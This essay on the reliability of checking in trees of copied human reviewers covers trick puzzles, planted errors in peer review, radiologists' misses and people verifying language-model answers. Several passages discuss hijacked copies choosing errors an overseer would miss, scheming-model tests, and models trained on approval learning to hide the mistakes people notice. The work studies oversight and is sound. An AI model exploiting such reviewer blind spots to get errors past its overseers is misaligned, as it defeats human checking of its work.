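Checking does help. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that errors in the agents' working multiplied 17.2 times when agents worked separately, but only 4.4 times when a central agent checked their results. This doesn't mean final answers were wrong 17 times as often. A parent can also recover from a bad answer without recognizing it as bad. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) reports that errors in sub-problems often carried over when a model merged the results, but the model sometimes solved the larger problem anyway.

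The toy model treats s as the same for every corruption, which can be as misleading as treating h(q) as the same for every question. Suppose every parent catches the same 95% of corruptions and misses the other 5%. The average s at the first parent is 0.05, as in the last row of the table. But whatever gets past the first parent gets past all the others too, so the expected number of corruptions that reach the root of the smaller tree is about 0.06, nearly 30,000 times the figure in the table. This is more realistic for a tree of identical copies, since each parent shares the blind spots of the copy he is checking. A hijacked copy could make matters worse by choosing an error he knows Hugh would miss.

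## Trick questions that mislead careful people

Short puzzles provide the clearest evidence that people have blind spots. Psychologists have found questions that look easy and have a definite answer, but lead most people to the same wrong one. They wanted to study how people reason, not to attack anybody. People who fall for these puzzles are misled rather than impaired or hijacked, and often don't notice their mistake.

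### Five puzzles

A shop sells a bat and a ball for $1.10 together, and the bat's price is $1.00 higher than the ball's. What is the price of the ball? Call it x dollars. The bat then costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents. Most people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, Frederick (2005) gave 3,428 people, most of them students at American universities, a three-question test that included the bat-and-ball problem. Only 17% got all three questions right, and 33% got none right. On the bat-and-ball problem, nearly everyone who didn't say 10 cents gave the correct answer. Those who said 10 cents guessed that 92% of others would solve the problem, while those who got it right guessed 62%. Someone who gives the wrong answer therefore sees little reason to ask for help.

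Andrew Meyer and Frederick returned to the problem in 2023 with 59 new studies of more than 70,000 people. One experiment suggested that most people subtract $1.00 from $1.10, according to Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*. Meyer and Frederick think people accept the resulting answer of ten cents because they check it only roughly. Ten cents and a dollar add up to $1.10, and they differ by 90 cents, which is close to a dollar. When the stated difference between the prices was smaller, which makes the usual answer more obviously wrong, the share of people who got it right rose from 14% to 57%, according to Sex, Drugs and Economics' *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023).

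The second puzzle is a question with a false premise: "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People usually answer "two", even when they know that Noah had the ark. Erickson and Mattson first tested this in 1981. They asked four such questions, and people fell for them about 52% of the time despite a warning that some questions might be faulty, according to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020). This probably happens because readers compare a question with what they remember and stop once enough of it fits. Moses fits because he is also a major biblical figure. When Erickson and Mattson used Nixon's name instead, the illusion disappeared. Here too, the wrong answers are concentrated. In an experiment with 100 Americans, *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) found that 85% of final errors on such questions were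 the answer to the undistorted question.

The Wason selection task is a test of logic. In one version, four cards each have a number on one side and a colour on the other, and they show 3, 8, green and brown. A friend claims that every card with an even number is green on the back. Which cards do you need to turn over to find out whether he is lying? The answer is the 8 and the brown card, because only an even number paired with brown can prove him wrong. The green card is no use, since the claim allows any number behind it. When Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, gave this to about 600 students in Nairobi, 14% got it right. A common mistake is to turn over the 8 and the green card, which are the two the friend mentioned. About 65% of people made the equivalent choice in Wason's original study, according to Cresswell and Speelman (2020), in *Does mathematics training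 lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?*

In another puzzle that Cresswell and Speelman used, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is a married person looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is a married person looking at her. But more than 80% of people say that there isn't enough information, because they aren't told whether Anne is married. The psychologist Keith Stanovich sees this as a test of whether people settle for the answer that takes the least work instead of going through both cases.

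The last example is closer to a decision someone might face. One per cent of 40-year-old women who attend screening have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer? Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. About 95 of the other 990 also test positive. So about 7.8% of the women who test positive (8 of 103) have cancer. People's answers are usually far too high, and someone who ignores how rare the disease is will say 80%. Across this problem and a similar one about car accidents, only 11% of Enke and colleagues' students came within five percentage points of the right answer.

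### Warnings, money and time

Warning people about a trick question helps only a little. Sex, Drugs and Economics quotes figures from Meyer and Frederick in which 13% of people solved the bat-and-ball problem with no warning, and 23% solved it when a note told them to be careful because many people miss it. Other warnings changed the success rate by between −9 and +17 percentage points. A stronger hint, that the answer was not 10 cents, raised it by 16 to 23 points, but in some of the studies most people still failed.

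Meyer and Frederick then multiplied the prices by 100 and asked people to consider whether the ball could cost $5, which was the correct answer. Only 31% got it right. When they told people that the answer was $5 and asked them to type the number 5, 23% still typed something else, a result that Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) described as shocking. Bad reasoning can't explain those responses, because the task required no reasoning. A contributor to the forum discussion *A Bat and Ball made me Sad* wished that the researchers had paid for correct answers, since many people who take surveys only want to finish quickly. I think this complaint is fair. If almost a quarter of respondents couldn't or wouldn't copy a number, then a good part of the error rate in such surveys comes from people who weren't paying attention, and it is a poor guide to how a careful person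 would do.

Enke and colleagues tested whether larger rewards reduce these errors. They offered some students a bonus of $1.30 for a correct answer and others $130, which was more than a month's income for most of them. Students offered the larger bonus spent about 40% longer on the questions. Their success rate on the bat and ball and a similar puzzle was 48%, compared with 38% for the small bonus. On the card task with numbers and colours, 19% were right with the small bonus and 14% with the large one, a difference small enough to be chance. The larger bonus also didn't help with the cancer and car problems when the researchers stated them as percentages. A panel of economists and students had predicted larger gains on every task.

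Enke and colleagues suggest that effort helps people reject a hunch but does not give them the right way to look at a problem. This fits the puzzles well. Anyone who doubts "10 cents" can check it with two easy sums, but someone who doubts his choice of cards has no such check and may look at them for another five minutes without thinking of the brown one.

Money has a small effect on the Moses illusion. Speckmann and Unkelbach paid some students up to 30 cents for each right answer and took away the same amount for each wrong one. The students with the most at stake fell for 39% of the distorted questions, compared with 45% for students who earned nothing extra. They chose "don't know" more often, probably because a wrong answer cost them money and a skipped question didn't, but they didn't give more correct answers overall. Replacing wrong answers with "don't know" would still be an improvement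 in a tree, since a parent can do something about a missing answer.

Beucler and colleagues measured the effect of time by asking each question twice. People first had five seconds to answer while also remembering a pattern of crosses, and then had as long as they wanted. They answered 20% of the distorted questions correctly the first time and 36% the second, and got 63% wrong both times. Even in the hurried round, people were less confident when they fell for a distorted question than when they correctly answered a normal one. If copies of Hugh reported small doubts like these along with their answers, a parent might know which answers to check.

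### What expertise does

Cresswell and Speelman gave a set of these puzzles, with no time limit, to 197 people at an Australian university, ranging from first-year students with weak school maths to 30 academics in the mathematical sciences. One puzzle was about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. Over a year, which one has more days on which over 60% of the babies are boys? The answer is the smaller one, because small samples vary more, but people tend to say the two will be about the same.

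| Puzzle | Weakest students: right | Weakest students: usual mistake | Academics: right | Academics: usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 60% | 31% | 90% | 7% |
| Wason cards | 5% | 47% | 37% | 7% |
| Jack, Anne and George | 19% | 71% | 53% | 47% |
| Two hospitals | 32% | 48% | 47% | 50% |

Expertise nearly eliminates the bat-and-ball error. It also helps with the Jack and Anne question, but almost half the academics still gave the usual wrong answer. On the hospitals question, the differences between the groups were small enough that they could be due to chance. The academics work with mathematics for a living and took as long as they liked, so it is hard to blame their mistakes on carelessness or poor arithmetic.

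The card task shows that experts can also share a mistake of their own. The cards in this version had letters and numbers, and the rule was that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choice is to turn over the D and the 7. Few academics made the usual mistake of choosing the D and the 3, but about a third turned over only the D. They knew that the 3 was useless but missed the 7. A tree whose Hugh is a mathematician might therefore avoid the mistakes that psychologists know best but make less well-known ones.

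Expertise helps people resist the Moses illusion mostly in their own field. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, tested people on mistakes about their own subject, and Speckmann and Unkelbach cite the study as evidence that expertise weakens the illusion. But experts can still be fooled. The Conversation describes biology graduate students who tried to answer a question about how many oxygen atoms are in water, although the question also said that water contains helium.

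Short lessons in the logic behind a problem may work better than general education. *Debiasing System 1* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier studies in which such lessons improved people's answers. It also examines why the lessons work, using problems some of which people get wrong by ignoring how common something is. A project could train Hugh this way for every known trap, but not for traps that nobody has found yet.

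### Are the questions unfair?

Some critics think these errors come from how people read the questions, not from faulty reasoning. Someone who answers "two" to the Moses question may have noticed the slip and politely answered what the questioner meant. Speckmann and Unkelbach tested this by including "This question can't be answered in this form" among the choices for every question. People still fell for 53% of the distorted questions in an online experiment that paid everyone the same regardless of accuracy. The rate barely changed when only questions for which people later showed they knew the correct fact were counted. In an earlier experiment by Reder and Kusbit, people found it easier to ignore the distortions than to point them out. If they had noticed each slip and then chosen to overlook it, ignoring the slips should have been harder.

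The wording of the card task could excuse some wrong answers, but not the usual choice of the D and the 3. In everyday speech, "if there's a D, there's a 3" can also suggest that a 3 always has a D behind it. A person who reads it this way should turn over all four cards, because any of them could break the rule. Enke and colleagues also stated their rule in a second way, that even-numbered cards are never brown on the back, and their students did little better than people usually do.

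Researchers also disagree about what the bat-and-ball problem measures. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* points out that people need some skill with numbers to solve it, even if they realize their first answer is wrong. If weak arithmetic were the only reason people got it wrong, a calculator would protect Hugh. Meyer and Frederick think it isn't the only reason, partly because of how people responded to their hints.

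The critics' strongest point is that the results depend heavily on presentation. When Enke and colleagues recast the card task as a story about a bar where anyone who drinks alcohol must be at least 18, 57% of students knew to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Only 14% solved the original version, which has the same logic. Success on the cancer and car problems rose from 11% to 26% when the researchers gave counts of people and a diagram instead of percentages. Frederick found that people do much better on a version of the bat-and-ball problem about a banana and a bagel that together cost 37 cents, where no tempting wrong answer comes to mind.

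These puzzles are also famous because people get them wrong, so they show that such questions exist but not how often one would turn up in ordinary work. Some no longer mislead most people. When Cresswell and Speelman included an old question about which sequence of heads and tails is most likely, at least 84% of every group correctly said that all the sequences were equally likely. Cresswell and Speelman suggest that schools now teach this. Working engineers also get feedback from colleagues, budgets and things that break, unlike students answering a questionnaire.

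### Trick questions inside a tree

These error rates are averages across people, so Hugh's own rate could be different. If 60% of people get a puzzle wrong, Hugh might fail on it 60% of the time, or he might be one of the people who always fail. Meyer and Frederick's experiments with hints suggest that both kinds of people exist. They called people "careless" if they corrected themselves when told that 10 cents was wrong, and "hopeless" if they still couldn't or wouldn't find the answer. Asking again would help a careless Hugh, but if he is hopeless, a vote among his copies would only confirm the error. The project could choose a Hugh who passes all the known puzzles. But success on one puzzle is weak evidence of success on another, since the academics who did so well on the bat and ball did much worse on Jack and Anne.

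Hugh would have big advantages over the people in these experiments, who usually spent a few minutes on a question and had no help. Suppose he knows that a tunnel and its station will cost $1.1 billion together, and that the tunnel costs $1 billion more than the station. He puts the station at $100 million, when it should be $50 million. If he routinely has a separate copy check each condition, one copy will confirm that the two costs add up to $1.1 billion. Another will find that they differ by $900 million instead of $1 billion, and Hugh will see his mistake. Almost anyone can do these sums. Splitting up the problem also works for Jack and Anne, with one copy assuming that Anne is married and another that she isn't.

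The habit matters because Hugh probably won't feel any doubt. He has to run the checks even when the answer seems obvious, which takes time and makes the tree larger. He also has to take the replies seriously. Most of the people whom Meyer and Frederick asked to consider the right answer still didn't give it, so a parent who already has $100 million in mind could dismiss a copy who tells him $50 million. Frederick notes that the solutions to his puzzles are easy to understand once someone explains them, so a copy who explains his reasoning should do better. In an ordinary group, one person who sees the trick could explain it to the rest, but a group of Hughs may not include such a person.

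Splitting up questions can also create traps. Suppose a parent studying tunnel safety confuses two disasters and asks a copy, "How many people died in the Gotthard Tunnel fire of 1999?" The copy may remember a fire in an Alpine tunnel that year and answer 39, but that fire was in the Mont Blanc Tunnel. The Gotthard fire was in 2001 and killed 11 people. The parent now has a precise figure that seems to confirm his mistake, and he may blame the wrong tunnel's design. The copy could have caught the error by looking up the fire or reading the rest of the parent's notes, but he has only the question and no reason to doubt it.

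The overseer might be even less suspicious than the people in the laboratory. *Memory and the Moses illusion* reports that people catch more distorted questions when such questions are common. In the experiments by Speckmann and Unkelbach and by Beucler and colleagues, half the questions were distorted, and participants had been told to expect some that they couldn't answer. If false premises are rare in a tree, the overseer's copies will probably miss a larger share of them than the participants did.

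A parent can also make a question harder by removing its details. Suppose he wants to know whether every tunnel over a kilometre long has emergency exits. He has four records, each giving only one fact about a different tunnel. The first tunnel is long, the second is short, the third has exits, and the fourth has none. An engineer who thinks about people trapped in a fire would probably look up the length of the tunnel with no exits. But if the parent replaces the details with letters to save space, and asks which records could disprove "if P, then Q", the question becomes more like the one about the cards than the one about the bar. The copy who receives it has the same logical problem, without the details about people and exits that would have helped him solve it.

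## Planted errors and hoaxes that expert reviewers missed

The bat-and-ball problem fools people who have no special reason to expect a trick, but journal reviewers and radiologists look for problems as part of their job. When researchers planted anomalies in the material these experts were checking, both groups missed most of them. Hugh does a similar job when he reads an answer from a copy below him, so these results give a rough idea of how often a parent would pass a corrupted answer up the tree.

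### Errors planted in medical papers

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, took a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, according to an early summary in the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts*. The number they found did not clearly depend on whether they knew who wrote the paper, had to sign their reports or knew they were in an experiment.

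William Baxt and colleagues published a similar test in the same year, in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* They invented a trial of a migraine drug, put ten major and thirteen minor errors into the report, and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency-medicine journal. The 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors. More than two thirds didn't notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. The fifteen reviewers who wanted to publish the paper found 17% of the major errors, while those who wanted to reject it found 39%.

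*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) also tested whether training helps. About 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, agreed to review three papers over most of a year, each with nine major and five minor errors. A later analysis of the same trial, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), reported that reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. After the first paper, some reviewers attended a one-day workshop, some studied a training package at home, and the rest had no training. On the second paper, the home-study group found 3.1 major errors, the workshop group 3.0 and the untrained group 2.1. Six months later, the gap had narrowed enough that it could have been due to chance.

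These counts understate how well the reviewers did. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, described in a letter to *Times Higher Education* how she reviewed a *BMJ* test paper with eight planted errors. She listed three fatal flaws, told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if they wanted more, but they never asked. She scored three out of eight even though her verdict was right. In the trial by Schroter and colleagues, 76% of the untrained reviewers also reached the right verdict on the second paper, recommending that it be rejected.

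This is little reassurance for a tree, because each of those papers had nine major errors. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each error, the average for the first *BMJ* paper, and noticing one doesn't affect his chance of noticing another, he will spot at least one of the nine about 95% of the time. A copy of Hugh who has trusted one bad survey, or a hijacked copy who has falsified one paragraph about the tunnel, sends up a report with only one error, which the same reviewer would miss 71% of the time.

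Training affected reviewers' recommendations for longer than it affected how many errors they found. Among reviewers who studied at home, 92% recommended rejecting the second paper and 91% the third, compared with 76% and 74% of the untrained group. However, every paper in the trial deserved rejection, so we can't tell whether the training taught people to recognize bad work or only made them harsher. Hugh could likewise get a perfect score on a test containing only bad answers by rejecting everything he received.

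Some errors require specialist knowledge to spot, but to spot a contradiction, a reader only has to notice that two statements can't both be true. Even so, according to the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review*, 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in the report of one clinical trial. Splitting up the work could fix this weakness. Comparing every figure in a table with every mention of it in the text is tedious for one person, but easy for a copy asked about only two numbers.

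### Looking straight at the target

An error can get past an expert who looks directly at it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search scans for lung nodules, a task they knew well. The last case also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of the average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) didn't see it, and eye tracking showed that most of those twenty had looked right at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, a failure to notice something obvious while concentrating on something else. Expertise gave some protection, since none of the untrained volunteers who did the same task saw the gorilla (Association for Psychological Science, *The (Really Scary) Invisible Gorilla*).

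A radiologist might reasonably object that a gorilla in a scan is irrelevant to diagnosing cancer, so Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, used abnormalities that a doctor would want to know about. They asked 50 radiologists to check scans for lung cancer, and the final case contained a 9.1 cm breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Of the radiologists, 66% missed the breast cancer and 30% missed the lymph nodes. More experienced radiologists did no better. In another study, 30 radiologists were asked to look for a broader range of abnormalities, and only 3% missed the breast cancer and 10% the lymph nodes.

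For a tree, this result means that the errors a node misses depend partly on what his parent asks. If Hugh tells a copy to check the arithmetic in the tunnel's cost report, the copy may do it perfectly and miss a line that puts the tunnel under the wrong river. Every copy with the same instruction may miss the same line, in which case a vote won't help. But Hugh can remedy this by sending the report to just one more copy and asking what, if anything, is wrong with it.

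People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search pictures for a tool among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. People who keep finding nothing tend to give up sooner, and they want stronger evidence before they say they've found something.

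Some psychologists suspected that the volunteers missed targets because they pressed the "no" key too quickly. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people take back their last response, the effect almost disappeared. Later experiments with harder images found that it persisted even when people could correct themselves. The effect also appeared in a hospital, where hasty key presses can't explain it. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a breast-screening clinic's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

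As with the Moses questions, a test in which half the reports are corrupted will probably overestimate how many errors Hugh would catch in a tree where most answers are sound. The comparison with the clinic isn't exact, because a radiologist gets used to finding nothing over months of scans, while each copy of Hugh remembers only what the original Hugh remembered. His expectations will depend on his briefing and his experience before he was copied. The project could therefore copy him just after he had spent an hour finding planted errors.

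### Hoaxes

Academic hoaxes are better known than any of these trials, but they are much weaker evidence. A hoax can show that a particular piece of nonsense was accepted, but it seldom shows how often this happens or whether anyone competent read the piece.

In 1996 the cultural studies journal *Social Text* published an essay by the physicist Alan Sokal that presented quantum gravity as support for a progressive political programme. Sokal then announced that it was a parody full of glaring scientific errors. The journal didn't use outside reviewers at the time, and no physicist checked the essay. The hoax therefore shows that a few editors printed claims they couldn't assess, but not whether a physicist would have caught the errors.

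SCIgen, a program that three MIT students released in 2005, generates grammatical but meaningless computer-science papers. Cabanac and Labbé (2021) found 243 publications that contained its text, and estimated a rate of about 75 per million computing papers. Anyone who knows the subject would recognize the nonsense within a paragraph, so probably nobody read these papers properly. The reviewers' failure rate is unknown because nobody knows how many such papers were submitted.

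The journalist John Bohannon came closer to an experiment in *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013). He wrote a paper about a supposed cancer drug with flaws that a competent reviewer should have spotted, and sent versions of it to 304 open-access journals. By the time he wrote up the results, 157 had accepted it and 98 had rejected it. Many journals showed no sign of having reviewed it, but 70% of the 106 that did review it accepted it. Only 36 submissions drew comments that recognized any of the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those papers anyway. Bohannon sent nothing to subscription journals, so he couldn't show that open-access journals were worse. His sample also included publishers already suspected of printing anything for a fee.

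Those 16 papers are the most relevant to an amplification tree. The reviewer caught the problem, but the editor overruled him, perhaps because acceptance brought in money. Hugh has no financial motive, but he may also dismiss a copy who contradicts him.

In 2017 and 2018, Helen Pluckrose, James Lindsay and Peter Boghossian wrote 20 bogus papers for journals in gender studies and related fields, which they called "grievance studies". Journals had accepted seven of the papers and rejected six when the *Wall Street Journal* exposed the hoax. The trio sent no comparable papers to other fields, so the results can't show that journals in these fields are unusually easy to fool. Some of the papers used invented data, including one about dogs in parks. Reviewers generally assume that authors did the work they describe, and usually have no way to check. Hugh would be in the same position if a hijacked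 copy claimed to have read a survey that didn't exist, unless he sent another copy to look for it.

The hoaxers also improved with practice. They used the rejections and reviewers' comments on their early papers to work out what the journals would accept. Someone who can keep trying learns where reviewers are weak, even if each reviewer is fairly careful.

### AI-written papers and false proofs

In 2025, Sakana AI arranged with the organizers of a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, to submit three papers written by its AI Scientist-v2 system. The reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI but not which ones. One of the three scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. Sakana's own researchers found citation mistakes in that paper and didn't think any of the three were good enough for the main conference. Workshops accept most of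 what they receive, and three papers are too few to estimate how often AI papers would pass. The test showed that an AI paper could pass review, but because it had no planted errors, it didn't show that the reviewers had missed a flaw that should have led them to reject the paper.

Invented references show more clearly what reviewers overlook. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, reported finding about 100 of them in some 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, another leading conference. Several reviewers had read each paper, and any of them could have discovered that a reference didn't exist by looking it up. They probably didn't think to, since human authors rarely invent a source. A false reference doesn't make a result wrong, and 50 is a small share of the thousands of papers the conference accepted.

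*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* calls such mistakes "alien" because people don't usually make them. Its example is an AI agent that tests whether another model is secretly scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which gives the test away. A tree whose nodes imitate Hugh well should make fewer alien mistakes, but an imperfect imitation might make some that Hugh has never learned to look for.

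The same paper cites Feldman and Karbasi (2025) as an example of false proofs that look compelling. They gave GPT-5 five fairly simple conjectures in optimization, and it largely solved three. Where it failed, it could still produce an argument that looked right until an expert checked the details. A proof checker would reject such an argument, but only after someone translated it into formal language. Bowkis and colleagues also expect the remaining errors to get harder to find, because a model trained on human approval learns to avoid the mistakes that people notice. If they are right, studies of planted errors overstate how many of such a model's errors reviewers would catch, because experimenters don't first discard the errors that reviewers catch.

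### People who check a model's answers

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that ordinary people helped by an unreliable language model answered hard multiple-choice questions better than either the people or the model alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. *Confirmation Bias* reanalysed the transcripts and found little sign of this on a test of factual knowledge. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. Hard questions probably cause both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the extra messages may have done no harm. But the pattern fits people answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't. That strategy beats both the person and the model alone as long as each knows things the other doesn't, but it offers no protection when the model is wrong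 about something the person doesn't know.

Recchia and his co-authors then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people used GPT-3.5 to help them choose between two answers to specialist questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people who talked to it were right 69% of the time. Those who also read an argument the model had written for each answer were right 73% of the time, no better than the model alone.

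The main experiment gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain and gave each of them 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer, revised their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

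Participants with the list got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%. GPT-4 got 75% right. After roughly 16 hours of research each, participants did no better than if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers. Some may have corrected the model on one question and wrongly overruled it on another, which would leave the total unchanged.

Research also made people more confident in the model's answer when it was wrong. Many had looked for something that contradicted the answer, found nothing, and counted this as confirmation. One participant was ready to assign 100% to a wrong answer because there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". A failed search is good evidence only if you would expect to find a contradiction when one exists, and someone with 20 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar point of surgery can't expect that.

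The list may have failed because its author had also made the error. For the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a beginner towards the right answer. Hugh would face the same difficulty if he asked one copy how to check another copy's report, because the advice could leave out the point that both had overlooked.

These participants were neither experts nor copies of one another, and the protocols were very simple, so the results don't rule out better forms of oversight. People moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, but less than when it was right. A parent who saw how far each copy's confidence had shifted might therefore learn something that isn't visible in the copy's final answer.

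Experts do better on some material, but they still struggle to find the exact flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long answers with known errors in medicine, science, mathematics, programming and Lojban. On a set of deliberately difficult medical questions, a single clinician correctly described the error in only 34% of the flawed answers, compared with 80% for the best AI model. In programming, experts read arguments about whether a piece of code worked. When an argument reached the wrong verdict, they correctly explained the flaw about 60% of the time. When the verdict was right but the reasoning was faulty, the rate fell to 26% for experts and 40% for the best model. An AI model graded these explanations, and experts often disagreed about what the flaw was, so the true figures may be higher.

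A correct verdict seems to make people less critical of the reasons given for it. In a tree, this matters whenever a parent reuses those reasons. Hugh may correctly learn that the tunnel is too expensive from an answer that relies on a faulty estimate of digging costs, and then apply that estimate to a different route, where it changes the decision.

### Do reviewers miss the same errors?

Extra reviewers help only if they notice different things. If each reviewer independently had a 29% chance of finding each error, three would together find 64% of the errors and ten would find 97%. In reality, some errors are much harder to notice than others, so reviewers often miss the same ones, though not always. Schroter and colleagues report that over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed its biased method of assigning patients to treatments, and they warn editors not to rely on reviewers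 to spot errors about a study's context. For an error that only one reviewer in twenty notices, it takes 14 independent reviewers to have a better than even chance of catching it.

Reviewers also differ in how many errors they find overall. *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9 around the average of 2.58 errors found in the first *BMJ* paper. If all the reviewers had been equally good and had spotted each error independently by chance, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. So some reviewers were much more skilful or persistent than others, and some, like Greenhalgh, may have stopped once they had seen enough. A journal that picks three reviewers has a fair chance of getting at least one good one, but every reviewer in a tree is a copy of Hugh, so adding more doesn't improve the chance of including a better reviewer.

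None of the trials had the same reviewer read the same paper afresh, as a second copy of Hugh would, so they don show whether someone who missed an error would miss it every time. The mammography study comes closest. It suggests that many misses depend on the circumstances, because radiologists in a test session caught cancers that had been missed in the clinic. Changing what a copy expects or looks for may help more than asking him again in the same way.

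### Checklists, time and hostile readers

General training has a poor record of improving peer review. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) pooled four training trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, although results varied between trials. In *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (2012), Houry, Green and Callaham paired new reviewers with experienced ones for their first three reviews. The mentored reviewers' later reviews were no better than those of new reviewers who had received only written advice.

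More specific help seems more effective. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, randomly assigned papers to receive an extra review by a statistician, a suggestion that reviewers use a reporting checklist, both or neither. Adding a statistician improved the papers, but suggesting the checklist made no clear difference. A checklist may work better when people have to fill it in. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), junior researchers who had trained with an online checklist were more accurate than journals' usual reviewers at spotting missing information in reports of clinical trials.

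These studies measured whether a paper reported everything it should, not whether what it reported was true. A checklist would catch an impaired copy of Hugh who had left out ventilation, but it would do little against a hijacked copy, who could fill in every box and lie in one. A journal can hire a statistician, but Hugh can only ask a copy of himself to concentrate on the statistics. That may stop the copy from overlooking them, but it won't teach him any statistics he doesn't already know.

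There is less evidence about extra time. The freelancers' 20 minutes of research increased their confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones, which suggests that extra time does little to help people who don't know what to look for.

Researchers have hardly tested hostile readers, who assume that something is wrong and try to find it. Some *BMJ* reviewers realized that the papers had been deliberately spoiled and said they looked harder as a result, but the trial didn't measure how much more they found. Giving the reader a correct solution for comparison might help. When Recchia and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 a correct solution alongside a flawed one, it identified the first error in 79% of difficult science problems. The best result without the correct solution was 69%, though the gap was small enough to leave some doubt.

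Hugh won't have a correct solution, but he can ask a second copy to estimate the tunnel's cost without seeing the existing estimate, and compare the two. The second copy has no answer to confirm, so it avoids the mistake that the freelancers made. If the estimates differ, at least one is wrong, and Hugh can trace where the reasoning diverges. If they agree, they may still both be wrong because both copies trusted the same bad survey.

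## Distressing material and the quality of judgment

The people who overlooked Moses and the gorilla were calm. Upsetting material could spoil an answer in another way, without convincing the reader of anything or giving him a reason to change his answer, as a threat would. The copy of Hugh who reads survivors' accounts of tunnel fires is an example of a node impaired like this. Fear might keep drawing his attention back to the accounts, so that he loses track of the airflow figures. Disgust might make him eager to blame the tunnel's operator and too ready to accept evidence of negligence. Grief or panic might make him stop early, and if he lost contact with reality, he could send back something unrelated to tunnels.

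### Acute stress

Psychologists usually study stress by making volunteers do something unpleasant, such as giving a speech to evaluators or holding a hand in ice water, and then testing how well they think. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, combined the results of 51 such experiments, which had 2,486 participants in total. The table gives their results in standard deviations, and a minus sign means stress made people perform worse.

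| Ability | Average effect of stress | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory (keeping information in mind and updating it) | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.06 |
| Cognitive flexibility (switching between rules or ways of thinking) | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 |
| Cognitive inhibition (ignoring distractions) | −0.21 | −0.38 to −0.04 |
| Response inhibition (holding back an automatic response) | +0.30 | +0.02 to +0.57 |

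A stressed copy of Hugh might therefore forget the first airflow figure by the time he reaches the third, keep using a method that has stopped working, and find it hard to ignore a survivor's story. The working memory result is the most secure because it rests on 34 experiments, while the flexibility result rests on only six. The two inhibition results depend on how the tasks are classified. In a commentary on the meta-analysis, Dang (2017) argued that many tasks were in the wrong category, such as repeating a list in order, which he considered a test of working memory. Shields (2017) replied in *Response* that the categories followed earlier research and that Dang's alternative had little support.

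These effects are small. An effect of −0.20 means that the average stressed person did worse than about 58% of unstressed people, compared with 50% if stress had no effect. If Hugh normally fails on 1% of questions, a drop of that size would raise his failure rate to about 1.7%. This is a rough estimate, because it assumes that his performance follows a bell curve and varies between attempts as much as performance varies between people. At 1.7%, a vote among several copies would still remove most of the errors.

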